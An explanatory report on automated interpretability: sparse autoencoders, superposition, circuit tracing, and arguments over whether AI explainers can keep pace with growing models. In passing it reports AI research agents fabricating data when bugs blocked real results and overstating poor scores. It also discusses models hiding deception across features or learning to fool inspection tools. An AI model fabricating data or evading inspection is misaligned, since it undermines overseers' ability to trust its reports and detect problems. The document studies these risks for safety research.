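# Whether automated interpretability keeps pace with the growing complexity of AI models

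## How a language model is taken apart, and what there is to explain

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain the inner workings of other AI models. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output, and try to work out what those numbers stand for and how they produce the network's behaviour. The field exists because developers do not write a modern AI system's internal procedures. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

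More capable language models can do more of the work of explaining how models function, but they may also contain more that needs explaining. Researchers disagree about whether the ability to explain or the amount to explain grows faster. This section introduces the terms needed to describe that disagreement, starting with the internal structure of a language model.

### Layers, activations and features

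A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the list instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The list after layer 20 is therefore the starting list plus the contributions of forty components. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token.

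Looking for meaning in the individual numbers, or neurons, mostly fails. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a neuron in a large language model rarely corresponds to one clean concept, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern in activations, usually a direction, that stands for one property or concept. A direction is a fixed set of proportions between the numbers in the list. The further an activation extends along the "French text" direction, the more strongly the model represents French. Barez and colleagues add the condition that raising or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour in a matching way.

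Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is, and they need to settle that before they can count features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, though they admitted this was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, but three concepts are useful to the model: French text, dogs and computer code. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, but they can be 120 degrees apart, with French at (1, 0), dogs at (−0.5, 0.87) and code at (−0.5, −0.87). Small networks trained by Elhage and colleagues learned this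 triangular arrangement without having it built in, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a worked example.

To read a concept back, a later part of the model multiplies the activation by that concept's direction, entry by entry, adds up the results and sets the total to zero if it is negative. A token about dogs has the activation (−0.5, 0.87). The total is 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so setting the negatives to zero correctly leaves only dogs. A French sentence about a dog gives (0.5, 0.87), and French and dogs each read 0.5, so the model recovers the right concepts at half strength. If all three concepts are equally present, they cancel to (0, 0). A token with none of the concepts has the same activation, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

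So the trick works when concepts rarely turn up together. Researchers call such features sparse. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network five features of unequal importance. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

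Real activations have thousands of dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Shi and colleagues find that, with a suitable decoding method, the width a layer needs grows in proportion to the number of features active at once, and only logarithmically with the total number. We therefore can't infer the number of features from a layer's width. Superposition is still only a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

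### What a sparse autoencoder does

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a large set, recovering that set would turn an unreadable list of numbers into a short list of concepts. Methods that attempt this are called dictionary learning. The standard one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model they want to explain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call that model the subject model.

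Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized production model from Anthropic. Their SAE starts with an encoder, which takes one activation $x$ and gives every entry in a dictionary a score. For entry $i$ it multiplies $x$ by a set of learned weights $w_i$, adds an offset $b_i$ and replaces a negative result with zero:

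$$z_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The scores together form the sparse code. It is much longer than the activation, but nearly all of it is zero: on average fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, out of as many as 34 million. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code. Each entry has its own direction $d_i$, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their scores, plus a constant $c$:

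$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to reduce a loss with two terms (written here for directions of length one):

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse, and the second grows as the sum of the scores increases. The researcher sets $\lambda$, which determines how much the second term counts relative to the first. A low $\lambda$ gives an accurate reconstruction but uses many active entries, which makes it hard for a person to read. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer active entries but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Gao and colleagues replaced the second term with a rule that keeps only the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, so the researcher can choose the number of active entries directly.

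Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent may or may not match a real feature of the subject model, and much of the later argument depends on whether it does. The researcher picks the number of latents before training, so a dictionary with a million entries is not evidence of a million features. Known defects weaken the match further. Two latents can duplicate each other, and one broad concept can split into several narrow latents as the dictionary grows. A latent for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. Barez and colleagues also report that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half the latents are the same in both runs.

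The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares its error with the error of a lazy guess, the average activation every time:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than the average. Each of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained reached at least 0.65. The part that an SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is the unexplained residual, or "dark matter". (It has nothing to do with the residual stream, despite the name.)

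FVE is easy to over-read. Take the two-dimensional example again and give an SAE the three true directions for both encoding and decoding. If every token carries one concept, with the three equally common, FVE is 1. If every token carries two, with the pairs equally common, the code still picks out the correct pair every time, but at half strength, and FVE drops to 0.75 although no concept has been misnamed. The opposite error is worse. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, where two SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance while only 3 of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. (Another design, given data of the same kind, recovered 99.9% of them.)

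A component's share of the variance does not track its importance either. Shi and colleagues also summarise a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into a small component, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they replaced the small component with that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. No one seems to have replicated this yet, but it suggests that a small residual could contain something that matters to behaviour.

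### From features to mechanisms

An SAE identifies the features present at one layer but doesn't show how they produce the features in later layers. A transcoder partly does. It has the same parts as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents represent the MLP's computation and not just its result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) went further with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can also contribute to the output of every later MLP. Ameisen and colleagues substituted it for the MLPs of an 18-layer language model and called the result a replacement model. This let them draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, which shows which features cause which others. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, defines the graph by the direct effect that each active latent, input token and error node has on every other latent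 and on the output.

The error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these nodes included and attention fixed as it was in the original run, the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, when the transcoder's reconstructions fully replace the MLP outputs without this correction, the two models agree on the most likely next token for only about half of prompts. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Anthropic's announcement of the library, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

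### Four things an explanation might have to cover

"Explaining a model" can mean at least four things, and "complexity" has a different meaning for each.

For features, complexity is a count: how many distinct concepts the model represents, including rare ones and ones with no human name.

Features interact through connections, and there are many more possible connections than features. If 300 latents are active at each of two layers, a single token allows 90,000 connections between them. Two dictionaries of a million latents each allow a trillion over all inputs. Most of these are presumably negligible, but the real ones can't be identified by size alone. Olah and colleagues argue in a 2025 report, discussed by Shi and colleagues, that when features overlap, the measured connection between any two also includes contributions from others that share their directions. For one feature in a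 one-layer language model, the real connections and this interference overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues label the report low-confidence.

An algorithm is a procedure that works across many inputs, such as a method for adding numbers. A collection of attribution graphs is not an algorithm. In an addition example that Shi and colleagues cite, the decomposition gave every sum its own latent, producing a lookup table instead of a general rule. The complexity of an algorithm is closer to the length of its shortest correct description, and it need not rise with the number of features. A larger model that had replaced memorised answers with a general method would be simpler in this respect. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain only the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, whereas much of the behaviour people care about unfolds over thousands of tokens.

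Goals and dispositions are what a model tends to do across situations, including situations nobody has tested. They are the usual concern in AI safety, and a list of a model's features is not enough to determine them. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to lying, deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying and from actually lying. A model needs some representation of deceit even to summarise a spy novel. A disposition is more complex the more it depends on circumstances. A model with a hundred million features could have a simple, stable disposition, while a small model could behave well except on one rare trigger. Evidence that feature counts grow with model size is therefore only indirect evidence about whether goals become harder to find.

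### Why researchers turned to automation

In early work on the insides of neural networks, researchers mostly inspected neurons by hand, one at a time, and wrote down what they saw. That is workable for hundreds of features. If a careful label takes ten minutes, one person can write about fifty a day. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, which covers one layer of one model, had some 12 million live latents (the other 65% did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens). Labelling them at that pace would take two million hours, or roughly a thousand working years. The open Gemma Scope collection, which covers every layer of two fairly small Google models and selected layers of a third, contains more than 400 SAEs. Because an SAE fits the activations at one place in one subject model, much of the work has to be repeated for each new model.

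So researchers gave the labelling to language models. The model that produces an explanation is called the explainer model, and sometimes a model also checks explanations. For each of several selected features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model from the same family as the subject model, rate how well about a thousand pieces of text fitted the proposed description. In newer methods that train a model to explain activations directly, the explainer usually starts as a copy of the subject model. With either approach, human labour is no longer the main constraint, and the supply of explanations depends on how good the explainers are and how much computing power is available to run them.

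People who rely on this work need to know its coverage, the share of what matters in a subject model that someone has correctly explained. Nobody has measured coverage directly, which would require a test of whether each explanation is right and some idea of everything there is to explain, including whatever is in the residual. FVE and label scores are stand-ins that each apply to only part of the problem. Coverage could be high for common features and close to zero for dispositions in the same model. A new generation of models brings better explainers but also a subject model that may contain more to explain, so coverage could rise or fall.

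## The case that better models will supply the interpretive work

Optimists expect coverage to rise, because the models that need explaining can also do the explaining. People at several AI companies hold some version of this view, though none of them seems to have set it out formally. Their reasoning, which amounts to a bootstrapping argument, goes like this:

1. Interpreting a model is cognitive labour. Someone looks at activations, guesses what they stand for, designs a test and revises the guess.
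2. Each new generation of models can do more of this labour, and do it better.
3. Developers can copy a model and run the copies in parallel, which nobody can do with a trained researcher.
4. Interpretive capacity (the amount of correct explanation that the available explainer models, tools and compute can produce) therefore grows with the capability that made interpretation necessary.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes the search for circuits as still labour-intensive, combining causal experiments with manual analysis. Some newer methods automate part of this work. In circuit probing, for example, an optimiser looks for the smallest part of a network that computes an intermediate quantity, but a researcher first has to guess what that quantity is. The bootstrapping argument is that models will make these guesses too.

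### Labour that scales with the models

In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then predicted from each explanation how strongly the neuron would respond to various texts, and OpenAI scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI's researchers took on the project because they thought people could not inspect networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters by hand. More broadly, they wanted to automate alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), and they liked this approach because it "scales with the pace of AI development". They expected explanations to improve as models became more intelligent and more helpful as assistants.

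The first results pointed both ways. Stronger explainer models earned higher average scores, but the method worked less well on larger subject models.

GPT-4 was also much more powerful than the model it was explaining. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* points out that this is awkward if nobody knows whether the assistant itself is trustworthy. OpenAI's researchers hoped that smaller, trustworthy models would either carry out a full audit or teach them enough to build better auditing methods. But if auditors can only use models they already trust, they will have to rely on an older or smaller model than the one they need to audit, so the second premise would still hold, but with a lag.

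*You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the more ambitious prediction that the field will soon find "scaling laws" for interpretability. A scaling law is a regular relationship between inputs and results. The best-known ones let developers forecast how much a language model will improve with more training compute. With a similar law for interpretability, a developer could decide how well it wanted to understand a model and budget for it. Goodfire offers no such scaling curve to support its prediction.

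Goodfire gives reasons why research suits running many copies of an agent. If ten software agents all build the same feature, nine of them do redundant work, and they may break each other's code. Ten agents given the same open-ended research question will usually try different approaches, and the effort is worthwhile if one of them finds something. If they all reach the same answer, Goodfire counts that as replication. That probably overstates the evidence when the agents are copies of one model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. Running copies helps more when they work on different questions, and a dictionary with millions of unlabelled latents provides many.

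### Whether each explanation gets harder

Even if all four steps are right, they establish only that interpretive capacity grows. To conclude that coverage grows too, an optimist also needs a claim about the subject model. The most useful candidate is that a single explanation does not get harder as the model gets bigger.

When OpenAI published its work on explaining neurons, some readers worried that only a larger model could interpret a given model. Others replied that an explainer only needs to be above some threshold of ability, and that there's no obvious reason for the threshold to rise as models grow. A larger model has more parts to explain, but each part may be no more complicated than before. Copies of a good enough explainer could then do the whole job, and the work would grow in proportion to the number of parts.

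Suppose, for example, that every neuron in a toy network performs one simple operation on two neurons in the layer below. A neuron in layer 6 then depends on up to 64 of the original inputs, and one in layer 32 on up to 4.3 billion. Describing the layer 32 neuron directly in terms of those inputs would be hopeless. But an explainer that has worked through the first 31 layers only has to describe one operation on two neurons it has already explained, which is the same task as at layer 6.

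This carries over to a real model only if explanations are local, meaning that a part's immediate surroundings are enough to explain it. OpenAI gives an example where they aren't. A neuron that responds to full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. It responds to the same text in both cases, so an explainer can only tell them apart by following the neuron's effects through later layers.

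Explanations also have to be separable, so that one part's explanation stays true whatever the other parts are doing. Superposition makes this doubtful, because features that share directions interfere with each other. If an explainer has to consider parts in pairs, doubling a model's parts from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. The work grows even faster if the behaviour depends on larger groups.

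Building explanations on other explanations also lets errors accumulate. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 32 steps is entirely right only 19% of the time. If better explainers raise the accuracy of each step to 99%, the figure is about 72%. A modest improvement in explainers can therefore allow much deeper explanations, which favours the optimists as long as explainers do improve.

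Some readers rejected the premise. They suspected that a smarter mind uses more sophisticated algorithms and so takes more intelligence to analyse, much as a weak debater hears separate claims and misses how they fit together. The other side answered that one can always break a hard idea into pieces and teach it step by step. That is plausible for an argument someone has already understood, but less clear for a neural network, where nobody knows in advance what the right pieces are.

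### Amodei's race

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that AI can do much of the labelling but does not assume that interpretability will be ready in time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he describes a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he wants something like a brain scan for models that would very likely detect problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit.

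The 2027 goal of finding most of the problems in a model is less demanding than full coverage. A doctor can find a tumour without understanding every cell. Amodei mentions an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. That was also a diagnostic task, though a much less demanding one than finding most of a model's problems.

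His forecasts are harder to reconcile. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the diagnostic tool would arrive at least three years after the AI systems, unless the 2027 goal sets a much lower standard or something changes the pace.

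Amodei writes that Anthropic had used AI to label features and was working on ways to automate the search for circuits, of which he expected a model to contain millions. He also writes that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By his figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of what might be there, though the 30 million seems to count every latent in the largest dictionary, including those that did not fire in testing.

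But none of the three remedies he proposes relies on AI labour. He wants more people to work on interpretability, governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, some of which they could use for interpretability. Someone who fully accepted the bootstrapping argument would need that extra time less.

### When the missing thing is an idea

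More labour only helps if the field is short of labour. In Amodei's own history of interpretability, the mixture of concepts in most neurons held researchers up for a while. Inspecting more neurons would not have helped. Progress resumed when several groups realised that sparse autoencoders, an existing signal-processing technique, could separate the concepts.

OpenAI's labelling project ran into the same obstacle. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's neurons, about a third of one per cent, received explanations that scored 0.8 or more. This was partly due to GPT-4's limitations, since people wrote better explanations. But even a perfect explainer can't give a short, accurate label to a neuron that mixes several unrelated concepts. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may represent concepts that humans don't understand or have no words for.

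The online essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* poses a broader version of the problem, which is that alignment may need 10 to 30 years of serial research. Each step in such research depends on the one before, so adding workers can't speed it up. If a 20-year research programme includes five years of serial steps, it would still take five years with unlimited copies of a perfect researcher.

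Believers in bootstrapping can answer that coming up with ideas is cognitive labour too. A model that thinks ten times as fast as a person would also shorten the serial steps, except for the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. And since the key idea last time came from another field, a model that knows many fields might be well placed to find the next one. Goodfire gives an example from its work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, which behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might not see why, but an AI agent would immediately recognise them as the three stop codons, which mark where a protein's instructions end. This supports the reply only a little, because recognising a known pattern is much easier than inventing a new unit of analysis.

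Goodfire's agents also had trouble judging their own results. An agent writing software can run tests to check whether its code works, but research has no comparable test for whether a result is correct or when it's time to give up. Experienced researchers rely on judgement that they find hard to put into words. The agents tended to be too optimistic. Some made up data when a bug stopped them from getting the real results. They described poor scores as meaningful and accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy as a breakthrough.

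Human checking therefore became the bottleneck. If a team can check five results a day, it gets five trustworthy results whether its agents produce ten or ten thousand. Goodfire points out that unchecked experiments don't stop researchers from continuing related work, whereas unreviewed software can leave them stuck with a system they don't understand. But an unchecked explanation is still not useful to anyone who needs to rely on it.

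Goodfire had other models act as critics to address these faults, and it expected many of the faults to fade as models improved. Some may already have faded, since newer models have replaced the ones Goodfire was using, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But researchers also lack a reliable test for whether an explanation is correct, and that problem comes from the nature of the work rather than the model doing it. Until they have such a test, they can't tell how much of the extra output counts as interpretive capacity.

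### When the same labour builds the next model

An AI that can do interpretability research can probably also do capability research. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He warned that, if left unchecked, this acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also admitted that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

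If AI labour speeds up interpretability and capability research equally, it doesn't change which reaches its goal first. Suppose that, at the old pace, interpretability needs eight more years to become a reliable diagnostic tool, while powerful AI needs two. If both become four times faster, interpretability takes two years and powerful AI takes six months, so powerful AI still arrives first. AI labour can change that order only if it speeds up interpretability more than capability research.

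Goodfire's comparison of the two kinds of agent suggests that agents currently give capability research an advantage over interpretability. Agents that write software have more training data, more paying users and better benchmarks than agents that run experiments. Capability research also involves experiments, but a good part of it is engineering with a clear measure of success. However, Amodei noted in 2025 that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge amounts of compute, which is not true of training a frontier model. That may not last once they try to explain whole models, since OpenAI found even its neuron-labelling procedure quite compute-intensive.

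The better reply is that developers can choose how to use the labour. They could assign more copies to interpretability and fewer to building the next model, though competition gives each company a reason not to. Amodei now also wants external limits on the pace of capabilities development. He argued in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he wants the time for. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

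Slowing down and bootstrapping work better together than either does alone. In the example above, interpretability was six years behind, and delaying capabilities by a year or two would have made little difference. With both sides moving four times faster, it is only 18 months behind. A two-year delay would then be enough, provided that interpretability researchers could keep using the AI labour during the delay and that the final model was no harder to explain than the one they had planned for.

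## The case that models outgrow their interpreters

Pessimists expect coverage to fall even if AI labour increases interpretive capacity. They have four separate reasons: most features may be very rare, features can interact in a vast number of ways, stronger models may use concepts that people lack, and new models arrive before researchers have explained the old ones.

### The long tail of rare features

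In their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers found that an SAE needs more latents to capture rarer concepts. As a rough rule, if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE needs about a billion live latents before one of them is likely to stand for that concept alone. Their largest SAE had about 12 million live latents. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

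Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, made a guess at what was missing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about which streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model would have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion. Olah thinks that most features may be this rare, and that without a major advance in method researchers may never be able to isolate the rarest. (Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.)

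Suppose a model has a billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that the nth most common feature is active 1/n times as often as the most common one. Explaining the million most common features would cover 68% of all feature activity. Explaining the next 9 million would raise the figure to 78%, the next 90 million to 89%, and the last 900 million to 100%. Each of these increases is about 11 percentage points, but takes ten times as many explanations as the one before.

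This is a problem only if rare concepts have their own features. Anthropic's researchers point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. If Claude represents coffee shops in a similar way, it has far fewer features than facts.

The argument also depends on rare features mattering. Olah considers them less important because they are uncommon, which seems right for a feature that represents a coffee shop but not for one that represents a rare trigger for harmful behaviour. If a model processes a trillion tokens a day, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would come up about a thousand times a day. Researchers can't tell from a feature's rarity which kind it is.

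### Interactions between features

Even a complete list of features would leave open how they combine. With n features, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

A set of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, and a set of 1,000,000 contains almost 500 billion. Multiplying the number of features by a thousand therefore multiplies the number of pairs by about a million. The number of groups of three grows even faster, from about 166 million to about 167 million billion.

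These combinations would matter if a model stored something important in them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the possibility that deception is spread across weak activations of several features, and that the model deceives only when those features are active together. Each feature could have an accurate label about something else, so an auditor could read every label and find nothing wrong.

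The same commentary mentions evidence against this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a feature for errors in code, the model predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault weren't there. That suggests the feature carried most of the information about the error. But the researchers had set the feature to minus five times its normal maximum, not to zero. Such a large push in the opposite direction could also have cancelled weak contributions from other features with overlapping directions, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

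The main reply is that most pairs of features interact too weakly to matter, if at all. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet, which makes fewer than 44,850 pairs. If each token activated 300 of a million features at random, any given pair would occur together about once in 11 million tokens.

The number of possible pairs matters less than how many other features each feature meaningfully interacts with. If that number is 50 in every model, 1,000 features have 25,000 real interactions and a million features have 25 million, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of features. For the pessimists to be right, each feature would have to interact with more and more others as models grow. Superposition could cause this if larger models pack their features more tightly, but larger models also have more dimensions to spread them over.

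The reply is weaker for rare behaviour. Researchers can skip pairs that never occur together in their test data, but a hidden trigger might depend on one of them.

### Fitting a terabyte into a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a flawed assumption. They also object more generally that an advanced model is unlikely to compress into an explanation a person can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something much simpler.

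A short explanation of a complex model can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out the exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that models need much of their complexity for cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks often lie in these cases. They cite a 2023 Google DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other parts of the model were presumably involved too.

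Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They would rather study patterns across many neurons at once before examining smaller parts. Some sceptics go further and suspect that an advanced AI system's behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it faster than by running the system, in which case no explanation could replace testing.

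However, a model's file size is a poor guide to how much explanation it needs. A telephone directory may contain millions of numbers that can't be summarized, but one sentence can explain how it works. If much of a language model's size goes to storing facts, a short account of how it retrieves and uses them could still be accurate. The objection is stronger if the model's procedures are themselves full of exceptions, as the Chinchilla result suggests.

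Explanations can also be layered, so that nobody has to take in everything at once. Suppose one page summarises the whole model and refers to 20 more detailed pages, each of which refers to 20 others. After seven such steps, the bottom layer has 1.28 billion pages, but a reader can get from the top to any one of them by reading only eight. Similarly, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) reports that Olah thinks researchers could translate a neural network into code that people can understand, though the result might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Programmers can open any part of the kernel and work out what it does without memorising the whole.

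Layering makes an explanation easier to navigate but doesn't guarantee that the summaries include what matters. If a model refuses to help with weapons except in one unusual situation, "refuses to help with weapons" is a reasonable summary, but someone who reads only the summary will miss the exception. Barez and colleagues consider some loss inherent in turning a network's computations into an account people can follow. They add that researchers can't easily estimate how much is lost, because that would require understanding the network first. AI auditors could read all 1.28 billion pages, so human memory would not be the limit, but people would then rely on the auditors to recognise which exceptions are important.

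### Concepts that people don't have

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person who asked for it. Amodei gives an example from biology, where AI has improved predictions of DNA and protein sequences but people often can't understand the patterns involved. An explainer model's description of such a pattern might pass OpenAI's test for neuron explanations and still leave a human auditor unable to tell whether the feature is cause for concern.

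Olah expects this problem to appear only at high levels of capability. In the curve that Hubinger reports, interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models improve. The simplest models, such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. More capable models can represent the proper concepts, so their features become clearer. Olah expects this improvement to continue until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that point, the concepts would still be clear-cut but increasingly alien to people.

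If he is right, models become easier to interpret as they grow more capable over much of the capability range, and the pessimists are right only about models beyond it. But a language model can be far better than people at one subject and worse at another, so it could contain alien concepts in mathematics and confused ones in, say, physical reasoning.

The curve is a conjecture, and Hubinger's evidence for it is thin. He cites Olah's finding that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was more interpretable than AlexNet, a less powerful one. In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan questioned whether concepts that look human really are human when nobody knows how the network constructs them. Filan also pointed out that clear concepts may be hard to recover. People find their own concepts easy to understand, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain.

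Filan suggested the board game Go as a test. Programs stronger than any human player had been publicly available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from the programs' moves. As far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by examining the programs' internals, though he wasn't sure how hard anyone had tried. Olah had been more hopeful about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. He admitted he was speculating, but hoped people could understand its concepts with effort. He pictured the final decline in interpretability as gradual, with useful concepts taking more and more effort to learn.

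Hubinger himself thinks the final decline may apply only to unaided people. With an "amplified overseer", roughly a person working with AI assistance, interpretability might level off or even keep rising. The overseer may not need to understand the concept. If an assistant reports that a feature makes the model hide its mistakes, the overseer can act on that without knowing what else the feature represents. The pessimistic argument holds only if people can't grasp the consequences of alien concepts either, or have no good way to check what the assistant tells them.

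### The next model is already in training

By the time researchers have trained an SAE on one model, labelled its latents and tested the labels, the developer may already be training a successor. Researchers must then apply today's best explainer to a subject model that nobody has studied. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They argue that it widens because capabilities grow faster than interpretability tools can scale.

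A constant lag in interpretability research leaves the newest model partly unexplained, but it does not necessarily reduce the share that researchers can explain. Suppose researchers always need a year to explain a model, and the amount to explain doubles every year. They have always explained half as much as the current model contains, so coverage stays at 50% even though the unexplained part doubles each year. Coverage declines only if the lag grows, falling to 25% when the lag reaches two years.

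Our understanding of models could fall further behind if explanations of larger models need more rounds of correction. Barez and colleagues describe how three research teams studied networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. In 2023 the first team proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both. This work took about two years for networks trained on one narrow kind of task, and the latest account may still need revision.

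But researchers don't have to start from nothing each time. Model diffing, a technique Hubinger describes, compares two models to find which concepts have changed. If a new model keeps 90% of its predecessor's features, researchers could concentrate on the other 10% and on how the new features interact with the old ones. This should work best when the developer made the new model by training the old one further. A model trained from scratch with a different design may have much less in common with its predecessor. Developers can also wait until the explanation is ready, at some commercial cost.

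Neither remedy helps much if models change in ways that defeat the tools. Barez and colleagues warn of a possible arms race, in which sufficiently capable models learn to spread a computation across many components or hide information in tangled representations. A model could learn to do this without intending to. Olah and his co-authors earlier warned, in a passage that Hubinger quotes, that training a model to look right when examined with an interpretability tool might teach it to fool the tool. Developers can keep their tools out of training, but if they discard every model that fails an inspection and train another, they may eventually select one whose problems the inspection can't detect.

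## The case for partial understanding, and for models built to be understood

Some researchers think interpretability should aim to answer the few questions that safety depends on, such as whether a model is deceiving its users. They think optimists and pessimists are both wrong to judge it by how much of a model it can explain. Other researchers would rather change how developers build models, so that less needs explaining after training.

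### Answering a few questions

Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field at Google DeepMind, used to believe interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He gave up that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). Without a breakthrough, he expects neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour to be highly reliable against an AI far smarter than people. (He tentatively defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.) He still thinks interpretability is worth having, especially for the less capable systems that will come first.

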